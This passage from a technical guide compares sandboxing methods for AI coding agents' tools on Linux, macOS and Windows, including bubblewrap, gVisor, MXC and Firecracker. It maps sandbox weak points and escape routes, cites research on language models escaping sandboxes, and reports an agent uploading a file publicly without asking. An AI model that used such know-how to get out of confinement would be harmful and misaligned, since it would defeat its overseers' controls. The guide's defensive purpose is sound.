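  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind "$REPO" "$REPO" \
  --ro-bind "$REPO/.git" "$REPO/.git" \
  --ro-bind "$REPO/.claude" "$REPO/.claude" \
  --ro-bind "$PACKAGES" "$PACKAGES" \
  --clearenv --setenv HOME /tmp \
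  --setenv PATH "$PACKAGES/bin:/usr/bin" \
  --chdir "$REPO" --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --seccomp 9 \
  pytest 9< "$FILTER"
```

The harness starts it inside a cgroup, with the help of the service manager systemd:

```
systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=8G -p MemorySwapMax=0 \
  -p TasksMax=500 -p CPUQuota=400% -p RuntimeMaxSec=15min \
  ./run-tests.sh
```

Each step then takes something away from the tests:

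1. `systemd-run` creates the cgroup. The kernel now refuses a process or thread beyond the 500th and kills a process if the group needs more than 8 GB. After 15 minutes, systemd ends the whole group, including any processes that the tests left in the background.
2. Bubblewrap sets `no_new_privs`, which it always does. `sudo` can no longer make the tests root.
3. It creates the user namespace, which refuses nothing yet but allows the next steps to work without root.
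4. It builds the new file tree in its own mount namespace. Opening the SSH key now fails because the path does not exist, and the same is true of the Docker socket. Writing to `/usr`, to the installed packages, to Git's hooks or to the harness's settings fails because those mounts are read-only.
5. The new PID namespace makes signals to the harness fail, since its process has no number there.
6. The new network namespace makes connections to the registry, the host's database and every outside address fail. A test can still start a small web server and connect to it, because bubblewrap activates the private loopback interface.
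7. `--disable-userns` refuses any attempt by the tests to create further user namespaces, which closes off the risky kernel code mentioned above.
8. Bubblewrap drops all capabilities. The tests can no longer mount or unmount anything, even in their own namespace.
9. `--new-session` separates the tests from the developer's terminal, so they cannot insert typed commands there.
10. The kernel loads the seccomp filter and refuses the calls it lists, for example those that load programs into the kernel or set up `io_uring`. Bubblewrap has no filter of its own, so without `--seccomp` this protection is missing.
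11. Bubblewrap calls `execve` and `pytest` starts, with all of these limits in force.

`--clearenv` stops the launcher from passing on environment variables, including any access tokens in them, but it is not a kernel rule.

The script usually needs some adjustments. Many programs need a few files from `/etc`. The `.git` and `.claude` directories must exist before the sandbox starts, because bubblewrap cannot protect a missing directory, and leaving out the line for that directory would let the tests create it. The script still allows the tests to read all the source code, damage the working copy and fill the disk that holds it.

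Claude Code, by contrast, lets a sandboxed command read nearly the whole computer by default, according to Anthropic. This includes SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user adds those directories to a deny list. The default keeps more tools working, but it means that only the network rules protect the secrets on the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both network and file isolation, because an agent without network limits can send out files it has read, and one without file limits can change something that lets it escape. For the coding agent, it is safer to deny read access to the home directory and then re-allow the repository.

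If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default prints a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which stops the program from starting in that case.

### macOS: Seatbelt and the App Sandbox

Apple's kernel has a rule system called Seatbelt. A Seatbelt profile lists operations, such as reading a file, starting a program or contacting a system service, and allows or denies each one, often by path. The command `sandbox-exec` applies a profile, then starts a program under it. Child processes inherit the profile and cannot remove it. For the running example, a short profile can deny everything by default, then allow reading in the system directories and writing in the repository.

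Seatbelt is more like Landlock than a namespace. The SSH key still exists at its usual path, but the kernel blocks attempts to open it. Profiles can be very detailed, and they cover Apple's system services, which have no close counterpart on Linux. But macOS does not give the tests their own process list or loopback interface. It also has no equivalent of cgroups, so a developer can set some limits for each process but cannot easily cap the memory of the whole test run.

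Network rules are the weakest of the kernel's controls for confining agents. The macOS version of Microsoft's agent sandbox, described below, rejects rules that name hosts, addresses, ports or protocols, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of published notes on the project. The notes add that Microsoft's documentation recommends filtering host names in a proxy. Anthropic's sandbox does this on macOS. Seatbelt enforces the restrictions on the machine, and a proxy outside the sandbox controls which domains a command can contact.

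Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` years ago and does not publish a full description of its profile language. Apple recommends the App Sandbox instead, in which a developer signs an application together with a list of *entitlements*, such as permission to make outgoing connections. The application gets a private directory and can open other files once the user has selected them. This works well for a finished application but poorly for a coding agent, because entitlements are fixed at signing, while the agent needs different rules for the install step and the tests, and runs compilers and scripts from all over the disk.

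Agents use the deprecated `sandbox-exec` command on macOS. *The Windows Sandbox Deep Dive* (2026), an independent article, reports that Codex runs it with a Seatbelt profile, and uses Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Apple's own system software depends on Seatbelt, so Apple is unlikely to remove it. But a macOS update could change how a profile behaves without notice, so a team that depends on one should rerun its tests of the boundary after every update.

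### Windows: tokens, AppContainer and job objects

Windows gives every process an *access token* that records the user's identity, groups and privileges. Each file has an access list that names identities and their rights. The program that launches a tool can give it a *restricted token*, a weakened copy of the user's token. The launcher can remove privileges, disable groups, and add a second list of identities to this copy. With the second list in place, Windows allows access only if the file's access list grants it both to the token's usual identities and to those on the second list. A launcher can therefore create a new identity, grant it write access to the repository alone, and put it on the second list, so that the tool can write only to the repository.

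Browsers have long used restricted tokens. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document for the browser's isolation, describes a design intended to provide hard guarantees about what a piece of code can do, whatever its inputs. Chromium can be very strict because its developers wrote the confined parts to request files from another process. `pytest` opens files itself, so an agent's sandbox has to allow much more access.

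*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI built its Codex sandbox for Windows from restricted tokens, invented identities, separate user accounts and firewall rules, and that Windows users previously had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox Security Details* adds that the sandbox limits writes to the workspace and, in one mode, the temporary directory. The sandbox also places stand-ins for tools such as `ssh` early in the search path to intercept calls to them. These stand-ins can catch an ordinary command, but they work by name, so they deserve no more trust than the command rules in a harness.

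*AppContainer*, originally made for apps from Microsoft's store, starts from the opposite end. A process in an AppContainer has its own identity and almost no access. A file is out of reach unless its access list admits the container as well as the user, and even internet access requires a declared capability. (Windows capabilities are permissions granted to a container, not portions of the administrator's power as on Linux.)

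*Job objects* are the nearest equivalent of cgroups. They limit a group's memory, processor time and number of processes, and they can stop its members from reading the clipboard or shutting down the machine, but they do not control access to files.

### Microsoft's execution containers

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which turn one policy for an agent into settings for several kinds of isolation. *Process isolation* restricts file and network access for a single command and is meant for coding agents. *Session isolation* runs the agent under a separate Windows account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft also planned to add small virtual machines. GitHub (2026) offers process isolation in its Copilot agent, where users can switch it on for a session's shell commands.

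Holmwood read the published source code for *MXC Internals* (2026) and found that process isolation on Windows builds mostly on the older facilities. MXC creates an AppContainer identity and attaches the permitted capabilities. If the policy excludes graphical access, MXC also blocks system calls to the kernel's graphics and window component, which removes a large attack surface. MXC starts the process suspended and lets it run only after a job object is in place, so the process never runs unrestricted.

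How MXC enforces file rules depends on the version of Windows. On recent builds, it passes the complete policy to a new system function that starts a process in a sandbox. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* documents this function as experimental. On other versions of Windows, the standard build of MXC edits the access lists of the host's real files to give the container access, and has to reverse the edits afterwards. Holmwood describes considerable machinery for this, including a record of every change and a cleanup at the next start in case the program crashed. A Linux mount namespace needs none of this machinery, because the namespace and its mounts disappear with the last process that uses them.

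With session isolation, the agent's separate account cannot read the user's profile or stored secrets by default, and MXC has to share the repository explicitly. Sharing a folder also shares everything beneath it, and Holmwood found an emergency filter that drops requests to share whole drives and system folders. The filter compares path names, and comments in its code list spellings it would miss. The exact rights of the agent's account were still undocumented in June because they depend on a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released.

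In June 2026, Microsoft's README warned that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, and that some generated policies allowed too much. According to the published notes, Microsoft removed this warning on 6 October, a day before the first stable release, without changing any backend at the same time. The notes also report that MXC has improved since June and, for example, now enforces denied paths on Windows. They still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than against a determined attacker. Holmwood, too, examined how the isolation works but not whether it holds. Until independent tests appear, the notes' advice seems right, at least for code that nobody has vetted.

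Side by side, the three systems differ in what a developer can express:

| To restrict | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Leave them out of the file tree, or refuse by path | Refuse by path | Refuse by identity, through access lists |
| Network | Separate network stack; TCP ports | Broad rules; a proxy must filter host names | Capability for internet access; firewall rules for one container |
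| System calls | Filter by number and plain argument values | No documented filter | Graphics and window calls as a group |
| Memory, processor time, process count | Cgroups, for the whole group | Some limits for each process | Job objects, for the whole group |

Linux offers the most controls for confining a tool, although the developer has to combine them. On Windows and macOS, a framework can hide the differences between operating systems behind one policy, but it cannot enforce a rule if the system has no mechanism for it.

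### One kernel underneath

All these controls depend on the correctness of a single kernel. The kernel keeps each process's account, capabilities, namespaces, filters and Landlock rules in its own memory and checks them when the process makes a request. If a flaw lets confined code write to that memory, the code can change these records, so one flaw can remove the protection of all eleven steps in the bubblewrap example.

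The controls still affect how likely this is. A seccomp filter keeps the tests from reaching flaws in the system calls it blocks, and blocking the graphics calls on Windows does the same. A mount namespace hides files but leaves most of the kernel's code within reach. Unless the launcher disables user namespaces inside the sandbox, they let the tests call kernel code they could not otherwise reach. Adding layers therefore helps against configuration mistakes and some kernel flaws, and installing updates promptly matters as much as any of the settings.

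Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock when hostile customers share hardware. As its reason for adding virtual machines to MXC, Microsoft cites research finding that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

Bubblewrap on an up-to-date machine is a reasonable choice for running a familiar test suite with packages the team already uses. Once the agent can choose a new package and run its install script, kernel flaws are a threat under the specification, and the agent needs a boundary that stops the script from calling the host's kernel directly.

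## Running tools on a kernel in user space

gVisor gives a tool a kernel in user space, the *Sentry*, which answers the install script's system calls in place of Linux. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018, and gVisor's *Blog* announced in October 2026 that the project is moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

The launcher, `runsc`, can take runc's place under Docker, so a team that already tests in containers changes one option. For the running example, where `test-image` holds Python and the installed packages, the command is:

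```
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network=none \
  --memory=8g --cpus=4 \
  -v "$REPO":/repo \
  -v "$REPO/.git":/repo/.git:ro \
  -v "$REPO/.claude":/repo/.claude:ro \
  -w /repo test-image pytest
```

### How a system call reaches the Sentry

Most of what `pytest` does is computation, which runs directly on the processor. gVisor takes over when the program makes a system call or touches memory that the kernel has not yet supplied.

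By default, gVisor intercepts system calls using *systrap*. A seccomp filter on the test process catches the call, and the host's kernel sends the calling thread a signal instead of executing the call. The signal transfers control to gVisor, the Sentry computes the result, and the thread continues as if Linux had handled the call.

The alternative uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The tests then run in the processor's guest mode. The Sentry acts as both guest kernel and virtual machine monitor, but it does not emulate disks or network cards. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and systrap inside virtual machines, where a second level of virtualisation is slow. Many rented servers are virtual machines, so systrap will often be the better choice for them.

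The Sentry has to reimplement everything it offers. gVisor's introduction for security researchers lists system calls, memory management, file systems, a network stack and signals, all written from scratch in Go, which prevents most memory errors. If a test requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without making a host call. If one test worker waits for data from another, the Sentry may call the host's `futex` to put a thread to sleep. The Sentry's host calls therefore don't correspond one to one with the calls the tests make.

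This design also avoids the race that Sandlock has to work around, because the host's kernel never resumes the original call.

### One file open, in a container and in gVisor

When `pytest` opens `/repo/tests/test_login.py` in an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the whole system call. It runs the seccomp filter, follows the path through the mount namespace, checks permissions and returns a *file descriptor*, the number a process uses to refer to an open file.

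gVisor adds a helper process, the *Gofer*, which prepares the files before the tests start. The Gofer assembles the container's file tree in its own mount namespace and sends the Sentry an open descriptor for each mounted directory. The Sentry's mount namespace is empty. The file open then goes like this:

1. `pytest` calls `openat` with the path, and systrap passes control to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of the file tree and finds that the file belongs to the mounted repository.
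3. The Sentry makes a new `openat` call to the host's kernel, relative to a descriptor from the Gofer's tree. Its own seccomp filter allows the call only with an option that refuses to follow a symbolic link, which could otherwise lead out of the repository.
4. The host's kernel opens the file and returns a descriptor to the Sentry.
5. The Sentry records the file in its own table and gives `pytest` a number that is valid only inside the sandbox.

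A hostile package can't reach the SSH key in either the container or gVisor, because neither file tree contains it. In the container, however, the package makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, so it can set every argument and try unusual combinations until one triggers a bug. With gVisor, the Sentry writes the requests that the host's kernel receives. Some attempts to open files never reach the host, because directories such as `/tmp` often exist only inside the sandbox.

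Many descriptions of gVisor predate step 3. Originally, the Sentry could not open files and relied on the Gofer to open them. Google Cloud explained that the threat model assumes a malicious container can take over the Sentry. The current default, *directfs*, lets the Sentry open files itself. When announcing directfs, gVisor (2023) reported that it shortened running times on realistic workloads by 12%. The Sentry's filter now has to allow file calls, and the Sentry needs capabilities such as `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`. The developers acknowledge that this design depends less on the filter and more on Linux's own file isolation.

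Setting `--directfs=false` restores the stricter but slower file access. The delay is probably worth it when an agent installs packages nobody has vetted, but harder to justify for a familiar test suite.

### Network traffic

The Sentry has its own network stack, called netstack, which keeps track of connections and assembles packets. gVisor's *Networking Guide* explains that the Sentry cannot open network sockets on the host. It starts with a single socket for raw packets and sends all outside traffic through it. Netstack, rather than the host's much larger network code, is therefore the first to process a malformed request from a test.

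The loopback interface exists only inside the sandbox, as in a network namespace, so the host's database stays out of reach.

Netstack does not restrict where a program can send data, so without `--network=none`, a package script in gVisor can send source code to any address that the container's network allows. Developers can switch netstack off with `--network=host` for speed, which lets the Sentry create sockets on the host. Reviewers should look for that option because it removes much of the protection.

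### What an attacker still has to work with

Hostile code normally has to break the Sentry before it can take over the host through a flaw in Linux, and that flaw must be reachable through the few calls the Sentry may make. gVisor's *Security Model* lists these as mainly synchronisation, timers, signals and operations on open descriptors, plus the file calls under directfs. The second layer, gVisor's filter on these calls, needs no tuning for each program because it only has to suit the Sentry, whose needs gVisor's developers know. In the bubblewrap example, the developer had to supply a filter that allowed whatever an unpredictable test suite might need.

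An attacker would still gain from taking over the Sentry, because it holds file descriptors for the repository and can write wherever the tests may write. The Sentry is a large program that imitates a complicated system, and Go does not prevent logic errors. The project continuously runs automated tests on it with random input, which finds some of these errors.

gVisor's introduction says that an escape requires simultaneous exploits of the Sentry and Linux, which share no code. That is a fair description of attacks through system calls, but gVisor's own documents give exceptions. The tests run on the real processor, so a flaw in the hardware, or in the way the host's kernel handles traps and interrupts, may need no flaw in the Sentry. Side channels also remain, and so does any flaw in the container software that could make it start a container without gVisor.

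gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, while *Security Model* argues that nobody should assume virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself. Both are defensible, since a virtual machine's safety depends on how much device emulation surrounds it.

### Slow calls and missing features

Each intercepted call requires at least a switch from the sandboxed program to the Sentry and back. If the Sentry then needs the host, the host's kernel checks that second call against the Sentry's filter. The gVisor team spent months reducing the overhead of this check (gVisor, 2024). The Sentry also leaves much file caching to the host, which saves memory but requires more host calls. A long calculation makes few system calls, so it runs at nearly normal speed. Unpacking a package with thousands of small files, or searching a whole repository, makes many and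 can be noticeably slower.

Confined programs cannot use features that the Sentry lacks. gVisor's *Applications* says that `io_uring` is off by default, which rarely matters because most language runtimes fall back to older calls. Other gaps are harder to avoid. Programs cannot mount a disk image with a common Linux file system, use most special hardware or start a virtual machine with KVM. The Sentry also does not enforce resource limits between processes in the same sandbox. Docker's memory and processor limits still cap the sandbox as a whole, but a host limit of 500 processes would not count sandboxed processes one for one, because the Sentry keeps them in its own process table.

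The list of gaps is getting shorter. Since September 2026, gVisor has been able to run systemd and full desktop systems. Docker also works inside it, so a test suite that needs a temporary database container can use a Docker daemon inside the sandbox instead of the host's.

The largest comparison comes from Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. Tan, Liu and Chen ran 74,379 coding cases in both gVisor and ordinary containers (*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, 2026). The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers and 85.18% in gVisor. The gVisor rate rose to 86.91% after the engineers fixed the faults they found.

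Those faults were often small departures from Linux. One wrong detail in the `poll` call made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Syncthing failed because gVisor had no `copy_file_range` call and did not report when a program emptied a file. Other failures were not gVisor's fault, though they looked like it. A parallel build of an Android mail app often failed in gVisor because one task deleted a directory while another was writing to it. It also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, and gVisor's slower calls made the collision more likely.

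The engineers conclude that replacing ordinary containers with gVisor barely reduces correctness, though Tencent had already chosen gVisor. Results also varied by dataset. On one, gVisor scored three points higher than ordinary containers, which is more likely to reflect unreliable tests than a benefit of the sandbox. On another, it remained almost a point lower. Failures were concentrated in a few projects, so developers learn more from trying gVisor on their own repository than from the overall rate.

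A fault of this kind could waste the coding agent's time, and if the agent has been told to repair a failing test, it may also change correct code to suit the sandbox. Tan and colleagues recommend repeating a failed test in an ordinary container before blaming gVisor. An ordinary container gives the test code direct access to the host's kernel, so the developer should rerun only code that needs no stronger boundary, or use a spare machine.

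### GPU access

A test that needs a GPU gets a much weaker boundary around the driver. Programs control NVIDIA's driver mostly through `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for device commands. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, a component called nvproxy copies the parameters into the Sentry, translates any pointers and descriptors, and makes the corresponding `ioctl` call to the driver in the host's kernel, without imitating the driver's logic.

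The Sentry forwards these commands with little intervention, so GPU work loses hardly any speed, but the tests can reach a flaw in any command that nvproxy supports. nvproxy accepts only listed commands on three kinds of device file, and the Sentry's seccomp filter blocks the rest. nvproxy does not validate the memory buffers that the GPU accesses directly.

NVIDIA can change the format of its commands between driver versions, so each gVisor release supports only certain versions. A team may have to update gVisor before it can install an urgent driver fix. The running example needs no GPU, so its sandbox should not have one.

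### Code execution in claude.ai

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's isolated servers. Each session has its own temporary file system, and the code cannot reach the user's computer. These limits mean that an attacker who succeeds inside the container gains little, but also that Claude can do less there than in Claude Code.

gVisor suits this setting because Anthropic controls the machines and the container image, and many strangers' sessions share its infrastructure. Before launch, the company focused most of its security work on network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that starts containers. It reports that gVisor has been dependable across its products, and that its most consequential incident involved a proxy it had written itself. This is useful evidence because gVisor has been heavily used, but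 Anthropic may not have noticed every escape, and its account includes no test of gVisor.

### Three agents and their side services

In April 2026, gVisor developers Perot and Chen built a more elaborate arrangement, described in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (2026). They put three agents on one rented virtual machine with eight GPUs and gave each agent its own gVisor sandbox. The agents talked in a chat room and used models on a local server. The chat server and the model server also each had their own sandbox.

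| Agent | What it could do | Host folders it could use | Further sandboxes of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Run commands, search and fetch web pages, operate Chrome | Its settings and its saved state | None; Chrome ran beside the agent |
| PicoClaw | Run commands, fetch web pages, use GitHub with an access token | One folder with its settings | None |
| Hermes Agent | Run code in Docker, operate a browser, crawl websites, produce speech | Its home folder and a folder with a Docker socket | A Docker daemon, the browser, and five containers for crawling |

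Hermes Agent had the most careful setup. Its Docker socket connected to a daemon inside another gVisor sandbox instead of the host's daemon. Code that misused the socket would control that sandbox but would still have to get past its Sentry to reach the host. Perot and Chen also built the browser's container image inside a disposable sandbox because they were unsure whether to trust the project's code. A developer could run the coding agent's package installation in a disposable sandbox too.

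OpenClaw showed the limits of the arrangement without any attack. Its chat interface could not display a screenshot it had taken of a website, so it uploaded the image to a public hosting service and replied with the link. The image was harmless, but OpenClaw could have sent any file in its sandbox the same way. gVisor did not block the upload because the configuration allowed the connection.

To keep the demonstration simple, the developers also disabled authentication for OpenClaw's interface, gave gVisor wide access to host sockets and allowed every GPU driver capability that nvproxy supports. They advise keeping credentials outside the agent's sandbox, but PicoClaw's GitHub token was in its settings folder, where the agent could read it. One agent could also pass misleading text to the others through the shared chat room, however well the sandboxes separated their processes.

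Chrome, Docker, a PostgreSQL database and GPU inference all ran in gVisor in Perot and Chen's example, though the developers had to assign fixed network addresses to the crawling service because Docker's name lookup did not work. Nobody tried to break out, so the example shows that this software runs in gVisor but does not test how well gVisor confines it. Perot and Chen call the example contrived and say that a practical setup would sandbox fewer parts. They also admit that gVisor is hard to build into existing agents, which is one reason Hermes Agent did not get a new sandbox for every tool call.

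They call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient" for autonomous agents. The upload supports "not sufficient", but "necessary" is too strong, because a virtual machine can also keep an agent's code away from the host's kernel.

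## Running tools in a virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the tests their own complete Linux kernel and uses the processor to isolate that kernel from the host. The kernel is ordinary Linux, so `pytest`, Docker and `git` behave as they do on any Linux machine, without the small differences in behaviour that Tencent's engineers had to fix in gVisor. The isolation also doesn't depend on this kernel being sound. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the design paper for Amazon's small virtual machine monitor, treats the guest's kernel as untrusted and relies on the hardware and the monitor to contain it.

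### Guest mode and exits

Processors have long had a privileged level for the kernel and an unprivileged one for programs. Hardware virtualisation adds *host mode* and *guest mode*, each with both levels. (Intel calls these modes root and non-root operation.) The guest's kernel runs at the privileged level of guest mode, where it can manage its own processes and answer their system calls without involving the host.

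When `pytest` opens a file, the system call goes to the guest's kernel and the processor stays in guest mode. The processor leaves guest mode when, for example, the guest uses a device, touches memory that the hypervisor has not supplied, or is running when one of the host's timers fires. During this *exit*, the processor saves the guest's registers, loads the host's, records the reason for the exit and continues in the hypervisor's code. After handling the event, the hypervisor uses a special instruction to resume the guest where it stopped.

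An exit from a virtual machine, like a system call from a container, transfers control to more privileged code on the host. A program in a container can choose among several hundred system calls, many with complicated arguments. A guest can cause exits for far fewer reasons, and most need only a simple response. Device use is the exception, because the guest can send detailed requests.

### Two-stage address translation

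A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using a *page table* that the kernel maintains. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel controls its own page table, so the processor treats the result as a *guest-physical* address rather than a real one, and translates it again through a second table that only the hypervisor can write.

Suppose that memory pages hold 100 bytes (real ones usually hold 4,096) and `pytest` reads address 742, which is byte 42 of page 7:

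| Table | Who writes it | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's page table | The guest's kernel | Page 7 is guest-physical page 3 | 742 becomes 342 |
| Hypervisor's table | The hypervisor | Guest-physical page 3 is host page 58 | 342 becomes 5842 |

Suppose the harness, outside the boundary, keeps its list of approvals in host page 61. A hostile guest kernel can change its own table so that page 7 points to page 61. The processor then looks up guest-physical page 61 in the hypervisor's table, finds no entry and exits to the hypervisor. The guest cannot reach host page 61, whatever number it writes in its own table, unless the hypervisor's table has an entry that leads there. The memory boundary therefore depends on the correctness of the code that maintains the hypervisor's table.

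The second table makes address translation slower. Page tables usually have four levels, so an ordinary translation takes up to four memory reads. In a guest, each of the four levels lies at a guest-physical address, which takes four reads to translate, and reading the entry takes one more, so the four levels take 20 reads. Translating the final address takes another four, for a total of 24. The processor caches recent translations, so most accesses need none of these reads. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, a memory manager for agents' virtual machines, explain that hosts also use 2 MB pages to keep the remaining lookups fast.

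### The IOMMU

Disk controllers, network cards and GPUs can read and write memory without going through the processor's page tables. Without an *IOMMU*, a guest that controlled a real card could make it copy host page 61. The IOMMU prevents this by translating the addresses that devices use. The hypervisor gives it a table for each card that a guest controls. When such a card requests page 3, the IOMMU translates this to host page 58. Requests for pages outside the table fail.

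Most virtual machines for agents use devices emulated by a program on the host instead of physical ones. This program reads and writes the guest's memory as ordinary software, so the IOMMU does not check it. The safety of an emulated device therefore depends on how carefully the program handles the guest's requests.

### What KVM does and what the VMM does

On Linux, the hypervisor's work is split between KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, and the VMM, which is an ordinary process. The VMM sets aside some of its own memory for the guest, loads the guest's kernel there and starts a thread for each virtual processor. Each thread calls KVM, which switches the physical processor to guest mode.

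KVM maintains the hypervisor's page table and handles simple exits itself, for instance by supplying a missing page. When the guest uses a device, KVM passes the request to the VMM, which emulates the device. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, describes three kinds of thread in Firecracker. One serves the interface for configuring the machine, another emulates the devices, and the rest run the virtual processors.

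An attacker who exploits a flaw in the VMM gains control of an ordinary process, which the host can confine with namespaces and system call filters. A flaw in KVM is a flaw in the host's kernel, where those controls help little. KVM is at least much smaller than QEMU, the large general-purpose VMM that most Linux systems offer. Agache and colleagues put KVM at 120,000 lines of code in 2020 and QEMU at more than 1.4 million.

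### How a disk read crosses the boundary

*Virtio* is a standard for virtual devices. The guest's driver and the VMM exchange requests through a queue in the guest's memory. When `pytest` opens a test file that the guest has not read before, the data arrives like this:

1. The guest's kernel works out that the file begins at sector 5,120 of its disk.
2. The virtio driver writes a request into the queue, with the operation (read), the sector, the length, and the guest-physical address of a buffer for the data.
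3. The driver writes to the device's notification register. No memory lies behind that address, so the processor exits and KVM alerts the VMM.
4. The VMM copies the request and checks that the buffer lies in the guest's memory and the sector on the disk. It then reads the data from the disk image, which is a file on the host.
5. The VMM puts the data in the buffer, marks the request as finished and has KVM send the guest an interrupt.
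6. The guest's kernel passes the data to `pytest`.

When a tool in the guest reads a file, the host's kernel only has to read from one open file, because the path, permissions and directories exist only in the guest. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and say that in their experience a VMM mostly uses that frequently used code. They built Firecracker, a VMM, so they are not neutral, but reading from an open file is among the most common kernel operations.

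Step 4 is the risky step because the guest chooses every number in the request and can change the queue while the VMM reads it. The VMM avoids this race by checking its own copy of the request. Sandlock has to prevent the same race.

Even a small VMM can have errors in how it handles memory. Firecracker's June 2026 release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.16.0*, list two such errors. Firecracker had placed no limit on how much random data a guest could request at once, which could use up the host's memory. The new version caps each request at 64 KiB. The other error could leave a guest with access to memory that Firecracker considered freed. Both errors were in optional devices, and a guest cannot send requests to a device that the developer has left out of the configuration.

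### What each product exposes

QEMU can imitate a complete PC. Agache and colleagues report that it emulates more than 40 devices, including USB, video and audio. They also cite a study which found that it uses up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu release examined. The range of devices makes QEMU useful for running almost any operating system, but `pytest` needs hardly any of them. QEMU also has a machine type called `microvm`, modelled on Firecracker. The example in BellSoft's *Using Firecracker and QEMU microVMs* keeps a virtio disk, a virtio network card and a serial console, and loads the Linux kernel directly. QEMU is still a large program in this configuration, but the guest can reach much less of it.

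Amazon released Firecracker in 2018 for its Lambda service, which runs customers' functions on shared servers. Lambda had previously used containers to isolate functions belonging to the same customer, and virtual machines to isolate customers from each other. The engineers started from the virtual machine monitor (VMM) in Google's ChromeOS and removed support for USB, GPUs and folder sharing. In 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. It emulated a network card, a disk, a serial port and just enough of a keyboard controller to reset the machine.

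The list has grown since. Northflank, a hosting company, lists five devices, the fifth being *vsock*, a direct socket connection between guest and host. According to NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.0*, the December 2025 version added two memory devices. The 2020 version deliberately left out PCI, the standard connection for expansion cards, but version 1.16 has a preview of using it to attach devices to a running machine. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-5747*, the PCI code contained a flaw that might, under further conditions, have let an administrator in the guest run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. PCI is off unless the developer passes `--enable-pci`, so the flaw did not affect default configurations.

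Firecracker's other protection is the *jailer*, a launcher that confines the VMM before the guest starts. In the 2020 design, it gives Firecracker its own process and network namespaces and a file tree containing little besides its program and the guest's disks. It also drops privileges and applies a filter that allows 30 device commands and 24 system calls, compared with the 224 system calls a typical Ubuntu installation needs. A guest that took over Firecracker would control a process with fewer rights than most containers have. Other projects have adopted the idea, and BoxLite's *Jailer (Security Isolation)* describes a similar layer around its virtual machine process.

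*Cloud Hypervisor* shares much of its code with Firecracker but supports more features, including Windows guests, shared folders and physical devices. *Kata Containers* runs ordinary container images in virtual machines, usually on a server cluster, using a VMM that the operator chooses. The options include QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball. According to Kata's threat model, the virtual machine's devices depend on this choice, so a reviewer assessing the attack surface needs to know which VMM is used.

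*libkrun* is a VMM packaged as a library, which the container tool Podman can use through `--runtime=krun`. A Fedora Magazine article uses it to run Claude Code with a shared project folder, much as one would run a container. The article notes that the default memory is too small for a coding agent, and that the guest starts as root even if the image names another user, so a start-up script has to switch accounts. It also warns that the boundary is imperfect and refers readers to libkrun's security model, which treats the guest and its VMM as a single unit. The guest may therefore be able to open anything on the host that the VMM process can, so Podman's namespaces around the VMM are an essential part of the boundary.

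On macOS, applications can use Apple's Virtualization framework as their VMM. The application lists the guest's devices, most of them virtio, and the guest gets no others. Apple does not publish the framework's source code, and fixes arrive with macOS updates. Of the 22 agent sandboxes in Prasakis's survey, 12 use a separate kernel as their main design. He notes that container-based sandboxes run on a Mac only inside a Linux virtual machine, which Docker Desktop or a similar program supplies. That virtual machine protects the macOS kernel, but Docker Desktop shares users' home directories with it by default, so a container started with the right mount option can read the SSH key.

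The same problem is worse on Windows. Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor runs beneath Windows, and WSL2, the built-in way to run Linux there, uses one Hyper-V guest for all installed Linux distributions. By default, WSL2 mounts the Windows drives in that guest and lets Linux commands start Windows programs. `pytest` therefore runs on a separate kernel but can still read every file in the developer's Windows profile. A developer can turn both features off in the settings, but root in the guest can mount the drives again, so this only protects against accidents.

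*Hyperlight*, also from Microsoft, runs a specially built function or a WebAssembly module in a virtual machine with no operating system and no devices. The guest code can call host functions that the developer has registered. This isolates a small calculation very well, but `pytest` and `git` need an operating system.

| Product | What runs in the guest | What the guest can reach | For the running example |
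|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU, standard PC | Almost any system | Many emulated devices | Needs heavy trimming |
| QEMU `microvm` | Linux | A few virtio devices | Suitable |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Linux, Windows | Virtio devices; optionally shared folders and real devices | Suitable, mainly if the tests need a GPU |
| Firecracker | Linux | Virtio disks, vsock and a few optional devices | Suitable if copying files is acceptable |
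| Kata Containers | Container images | Depends on the VMM | For server clusters |
| libkrun | Container images | Virtio devices and shared folders | Convenient on a laptop |
| Apple's Virtualization framework | Linux, macOS | The devices the application lists | The usual choice on a Mac |
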